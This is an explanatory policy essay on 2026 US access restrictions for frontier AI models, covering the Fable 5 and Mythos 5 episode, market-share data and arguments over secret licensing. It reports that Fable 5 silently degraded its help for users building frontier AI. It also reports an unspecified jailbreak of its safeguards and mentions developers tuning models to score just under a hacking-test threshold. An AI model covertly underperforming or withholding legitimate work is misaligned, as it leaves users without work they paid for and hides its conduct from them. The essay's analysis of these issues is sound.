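The restrictions placed on several of the most capable AI models in 2026 are the closest thing yet to caveated approvals of frontier models, although the executive order behind the new system expressly creates no license. Unlike ChatGPT's warning, which a lawyer can ignore and still use ChatGPT, these restrictions could end access. In June, every customer of a new model from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, lost access to it in a single evening because the US government had restricted who could use it.

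### From a private access list to an unpublished framework

Anthropic imposed the first restriction itself. In April, it kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because the model was so good at hacking, and gave it to selected organisations through a program called Project Glasswing to help them secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. By June, about 200 firms had access through the program. Fortune (2026) names Apple, Google, Cisco and Nvidia among them.

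President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to help the government choose those partners. The order states that these provisions do not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

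On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had unusually strict safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the ban included foreigners living in the US and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both versions. Its older models stayed available.

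The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models already on sale could produce the same results. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

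OpenAI had meanwhile delayed its new model, GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. The model launched in July, the same month CNBC reported that the government was now using a program called Gold Eagle to dictate who could access restricted models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays the claim that Anthropic's Glasswing list and the list for Daybreak, a similar OpenAI program, both need government approval. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and the White House calls participation voluntary.

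The executive order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework for developers. On August 3, an official confirmed that it was finished but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, 2026) and on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the system as de facto licensing.

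### Which conditions need the deployer's cooperation

These releases came with several kinds of condition, and most of them work whether or not the deployer has heard of them.

| Condition | Who carries it out | What a deployer can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Partner lists for Mythos and Daybreak | The developer, by refusing everyone else | Apply, or use another model |
| Ban on foreign nationals | Anthropic, and in principle its customers | Nothing, once Anthropic had withdrawn the model |
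| Safeguards built into Fable 5 | The developer's software, request by request | Rephrase the request, or accept an answer from a weaker model |
| Storage of customers' data for 30 days | Anthropic | Accept it or stop using the model |
| Warnings in a system card | The deployer, if it reads them | Ignore them |

In a system card, a developer reports how it tested a model and what risks it found, so the card resembles a drug label.

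Access lists are much closer to the pharmacy checks on fentanyl and isotretinoin, except that an organisation can't get onto Anthropic's list just by signing a form. But a list only controls who gets the model, so somebody would still have to check that a partner used Mythos for defense.

Built-in safeguards come closer to controlling use. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and answer, and block any that look dangerous. It sets them to block some probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Since the July relaunch, Fable 5 has told users when it blocks a request and sent the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

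This margin makes deployers pay for other people's misuse. Before the shutdown, safeguards sent fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions to the older model, according to an Anthropic estimate that foxxelabs' *Anthropic's Fable 5 Shut Down by US Government* (2026) relays. An outside tester, Artificial Analysis, saw it happen in 8% of its benchmark tasks. Even a low rate can be a nuisance in automated work. Suppose the classifier wrongly stops 1% of requests, and a coding job involves 50 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one interrupts the job is

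1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

The weaker model may handle the blocked step well, but a company that paid for the strongest model would want to know which parts of the job another model had done.

Foxxelabs also reports that Fable 5 reduced its abilities, without notifying the user, when it detected that the user was developing frontier AI models. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.03% of traffic. An affected customer could neither follow the restriction nor dispute it, and might have concluded that the model was bad at the task.

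The unpublished framework creates the same problem on a larger scale. A hospital can't train its staff to follow a condition it has never seen, and the coming European duty to follow a developer's instructions wouldn't help if nobody had written any for it. Access lists and classifiers still constrain the hospital, but it learns nothing from them, so if it moves to a model without those limits, it won't know which uses the government was worried about.

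Anthropic would have found it harder to enforce a condition on nationality without its customers' help. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that if Anthropic had been able to check nationality itself, it would also have had to prove that its customers could. The companies that resell or host its models would have needed the same checks, and legal, privacy and personnel departments would have had to agree on what to ask employees. Cutting everyone off spared deployers that work, but they lost access to the model.

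When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it warned customers about the weakness that later led to the shutdown. It said it probably could not make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Deployers could do little with this warning. Three days after the launch, Anthropic cited it in arguing that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall the model. The government was not persuaded during the next two and a half weeks.

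### What customers did while Fable 5 was gone

The shutdown was a limited natural experiment in how deployers respond to a sudden restriction, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few companies could have built much on it. Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises businesses on technology, judged the immediate impact to be small for this reason.

Much of the writing at the time was anecdote or advice. *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5* is a developer's account of moving their automated work to Opus 4.8 and carrying on. Gartner urged companies to think harder about their dependence on models that a foreign government could switch off. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommended that buyers check for export-control risks. This advice isn't evidence that companies lined up a second model, though it may well have led them to do so.

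The most detailed measurements come from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post by an unnamed writer, used OpenRouter's data to calculate each model developer's share of the tokens, or pieces of text, that customers sent. GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, appeared to benefit most.

| Developer or model family | June 9–15 | June 23–29 | Change in points |
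|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| GLM | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| MiniMax | 15.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |
| Tencent | 13.2% | 10.6% | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| OpenAI | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |

The post concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost, but its figures don't establish this because they show only totals, not who switched. Zhipu AI also released a much better model, GLM-5.2, in the same week, which would have drawn customers even if Fable 5 had stayed on sale. MiniMax, a Chinese developer the order did not cover, lost more share than Anthropic.

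The size of the shift also argues against that conclusion. In the week before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's share was 19.1%. At that share it would have handled about 6.1 trillion of the 32 trillion tokens in the last week of June, and it actually handled 5.6 trillion. GLM handled about 2.1 trillion. Even if every missing Anthropic token had gone to GLM, that would account for

(6.11 − 5.63) / 2.14 ≈ 22%

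of GLM's traffic. The timing fits as well. In the three days after the shutdown GLM's daily traffic was below its earlier average, and it jumped only on June 16, when GLM-5.2 first appeared in the data. Some customers probably did leave Anthropic for GLM, but the new model seems to have mattered more than the ban.

OpenRouter's users are not typical businesses either. OpenAI handled under 5% of their traffic, yet 39.5% of American businesses paid for its products in June, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). Ramp provides companies with payment cards and tracks what they spend on AI. In its data, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4%, despite the shutdown. Some may have switched models, since a company that kept its subscription and used Opus 4.8 instead would still count as paying Anthropic, but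 the figure suggests that few customers were angry enough to cancel.

Ramp also tracks platforms that give businesses access to open-source and Chinese models. The share of companies paying for AI that used one rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June, or about 0.26 points a month, and then by 0.2 points in July. The increase should have sped up if the shutdown had frightened many companies into finding a Chinese alternative, but it did not. Most companies that used the platforms also kept their old suppliers, since 93.2% of them also paid Anthropic.

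Some companies may have added OpenAI during the shutdown and dropped it when Fable 5 returned. *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) uses card payments through Slash, a smaller financial company. Among software companies and startups with meaningful spending on either OpenAI or Anthropic, 26.8% paid both in June, but only 15.4% did in July. However, Slash gives no May figure for comparison, and its data are volatile. Total AI spending in the data fell by about 39% between May and June and then doubled, partly because of occasional very large bills.

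When a model was restricted, the easiest response for many big companies was to send the work to another model they already had. *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race*, published in eWeek before the shutdown, reported a survey in which 81% of enterprises were already testing or using at least three families of models. Anthropic's revenue growth did slow in June, largely because of the shutdown, and then recovered, according to Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* in the Financial Times.

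### Why many customers stayed away afterwards

Fable 5 sold less well than expected after its return. In the first month it accounted for 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the money, according to Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis*. It would be easy to blame the restrictions, but the two figures point to another explanation. Compared with Anthropic's other models, the average price of a Fable 5 token was

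(11.4 / 6) / (88.6 / 94) ≈ 2.0

times as high. Analysts and investors told Hammond that price was the main reason, and that older models could do most of what businesses needed. By August they considered political uncertainty secondary. Ramp later heard from businesses that were setting company-wide defaults to steer staff away from the most expensive models, as Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports. Those defaults work much as the dialysis chains' protocols did.

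One of the conditions did put customers off. Anthropic stores the data that customers send to Fable 5 for at least 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told Hammond that this had held back adoption. (Hammond attributes the rule to the Trump administration, but Anthropic's statement of June 12 describes it as the company's own policy and concedes that it is costly with customers.)

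Microsoft reacted before the government did. By June 11 it had limited its employees' use of Fable 5 because of the storage rule, according to *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* (Hale, 2026). The rule let Anthropic keep flagged content for up to two years. This is the clearest example from these releases of a deployer changing its behavior in response to a condition. The condition threatened Microsoft's own secrets, so the deployer's own loss, *L* in the compliance rule set out earlier, was large and easy to see.

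Anthropic introduced the rule to catch attackers. Microsoft, a cautious company, responded by using the model less, a choice that had little to do with reducing misuse. The same terms would hardly deter an attacker with a stolen account, so a condition like this can drive away the customers who least need watching. The rule still helps if the stored data let Anthropic find the attackers who remain.

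### What is known about partners and system cards

Researchers at Amazon, a vetted Glasswing partner, found the hole in Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, Microsoft and Google then joined Anthropic in drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily others could find the jailbreak. Anthropic hopes that developers and governments will use the scale to decide when to act. The Amazon finding would presumably have scored low, but that is Anthropic's own assessment, and the company had an obvious interest in reaching it.

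The partner list itself says nothing about results. To find out whether early access made anyone safer, researchers could compare how fast organisations fix serious flaws before and after they join. Suppose partners' average time falls from 40 days to 25, while similar organisations still waiting for access go from 40 days to 35. The estimated benefit is

(40 − 25) − (40 − 35) = 10 days.

The comparison would be fair only if the two groups would otherwise have improved equally, which is doubtful because the partners include some of the world's richest technology companies. Admitting eligible organisations in random order, as in the staged release to banks suggested earlier, would solve the problem.

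The traffic and spending data do not record whether customers opened a system card. Counting downloads would be as poor a guide as counting views of the hospital labels. A developer that hosts its model could run a better test. If a card disclosed that the model often misreads scanned invoices, the developer could check whether customers used the model less for invoices, compared with other documents, in the weeks after publication. If invoice use did not change, customers either had not read the warning or had not thought it worth acting on. The developer would have to ask some of them to find out which.

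### When a restriction sends users to another model

A restriction on one model does less good if the people it was meant to stop can use another. As a rough guide, the share of the original harm that remains is

*s* × *r*,

where *s* is the share of would-be attackers who move to an unrestricted model and *r* is how much harm that model lets them do, relative to the restricted one. If 90% of them switch and the alternative is just as useful, the restriction removes only 10% of the harm. If the alternative is 30% as useful, it removes 73%.

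The formula helps distinguish the two versions of Anthropic's model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Every other model Anthropic tested, including small, cheap ones, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in the Amazon report. For that task *r* was close to 1, so withdrawing Fable 5 would have achieved very little. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, by contrast, as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If that is right, an attacker without access to Mythos has no good replacement, and a strict access list is much easier to justify.

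The government may have had other evidence about Fable 5. Anthropic said it had received only a verbal account of the problem, and the government did not publish one, so outsiders have to judge the decision mostly by what the company has said. Anthropic reports that researchers from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

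Defenders also switch models. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reports that about 100 security leaders called on the government to reverse the Fable 5 ban, arguing that it disarmed defenders while GLM-5.2 took its place. The argument partly undermines itself, because a defender who can switch to GLM-5.2 isn't disarmed. But if GLM-5.2 is good enough for defenders, it is probably good enough for many attackers, in which case the ban inconvenienced both groups without stopping either. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 scored higher than Anthropic's coding tool at detecting flaws in a test by the security company Semgrep.

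GLM-5.2 is also an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. An order to the developer, like the one of June 12 that took away Fable 5, cannot take away a copy that a company has already downloaded. Only the company can add a stricter filter to its copy. A caveat on an open-weight model therefore has to take effect before release or depend on the deployer choosing to follow it.

Much of the open-weight use that OpenRouter and Ramp measured still had a supplier, because customers reached the models through a platform. A government could order platforms in its own country to stop offering them. Customers would then have to run the models themselves or find a foreign host, which takes more effort than changing one line of settings. How many would do so is unknown and probably depends on whether they already have the staff and computers.

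So far, lower prices seem to attract more businesses to these models than fear of a shutdown does. Fortune (2026) lists lower cost, easier customisation and more control over data among their attractions. GLM-5.2's price per token was about a tenth of Fable 5's. The saving per task may be smaller against a model that uses fewer tokens, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which used 16,000 where GLM-5.2 used about 42,000. An analyst quoted by Reuters expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement" (cited in *Quantitative Analysis*), which fits Ramp's figures. Businesses could still switch faster than a regulator expects, because a company that already sends some of its work to an open-weight model can send the rest there on the day a restriction takes effect.

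### The case for the regime

Early access gives defenders time. Suppose organisations with a model like Mythos fix half of the remaining flaws in their software each month. After two months a quarter are left, so attackers who then get a similar model find far fewer targets. Customers of those organisations benefit too, if they install the updates. The executive order also directs agencies to extend access, where appropriate, to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which could hardly compete with large companies for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral briefing for lawmakers, adds that letting agencies test models before release may reveal weaknesses and ways to misuse them earlier.

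The government can also act quickly. Fable 5 became unavailable the evening the order arrived, whereas Makena stayed on sale for three and a half years after its trial failed. A procedure like the FDA's would be too slow for a model that can help attack a power grid. The order also changed Anthropic's behavior. Within three weeks, the company had built a new filter and promised the government earlier access to its models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It is harder to tell whether this made anyone safer, because the bypass seems to have added little to what attackers could already do.

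There is also a sensible reason to keep part of the system secret. A published hacking test would show attackers what the best models can do, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. That justifies classifying the test, but it doesn't obviously justify hiding the rules on who may use a model and for what.

The Congressional Research Service lists several ways the voluntary system could fail. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Collecting details of the most powerful models in one place also creates a target for foreign spies. The order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for the extra testing.

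### Is it a license in disguise?

In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, a Cato Institute article, Londoño (2026) calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it is worse than an openly declared one. The FDA at least has to make decisions on technical grounds, under powers that Congress defined. Under this arrangement, nobody outside knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what made them safe enough to bring back, and companies have no formal way to appeal.

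The order's promise not to create a license doesn't answer this, because it covers only what that section authorises, and the government shut down Fable 5 under export controls, a separate power. A developer deciding whether to volunteer for a review knows that power exists. Anthropic's account also makes the report about partner lists more believable. Anthropic writes that it restored Mythos 5 to some organisations after the government's approval, and that it continued to coordinate with the government on the rest even after the controls ended.

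Londoño argues that companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable episode is poor evidence for that, because Anthropic had worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. If anything, cooperating seems to have offered little protection, which weakens the incentive to volunteer. In hindsight, the shutdown was not clearly worse than a full review, since Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days and a review can take 30. The threat of a ban works because no developer can count on the next one ending so soon.

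Secrecy also favors large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that only large companies had read the framework by September, and that the government had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. A small developer that wanted to obey the rules would have had to guess them, while its largest competitors could design their next model around them. A left-right coalition was asking for the framework to be published.

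Although Anthropic suffered the ban, its statement on the day of the shutdown supported a government power to block unsafe releases, so long as the process was set out in law and was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Londoño, one of the government's harshest critics, also wants Congress to replace the current arrangement with one that has clear limits. Both want the rules published, but they would surely disagree about how much the rules should forbid.

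### Proposals to open it up

The most specific plan is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu. Liu points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch a mistake. Under the plan, government-funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would assess the models, and agencies would still make the final decision. These centers have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from developers.

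The centers depend on government money, however. A center whose main client is the Defense Department may be slow to tell the NSA that its test is wrong, so it would be a better check on developers than on the agencies. Publishing how often the centers and the NSA disagreed, without naming models, would give outsiders some idea of whether the centers were really checking the NSA's work.

Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. If the framework now forbids such sharing, it has removed one of the few expert reviewers independent of both the developer and the US government.

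Liu also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, which would help deployers more directly. At present a water utility has no public standard to meet. If the criteria required, for example, a security team on call at night, the utility could hire one before applying. Unlike a secret list, the access list would then change how the utility protects itself before it received the model.

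A utility could also game published criteria by hiring the team and dismissing it after admission. The developer could reduce that risk by granting access for six months at a time and asking at each renewal for a log of the flaws the utility found using the model and the dates it fixed them.
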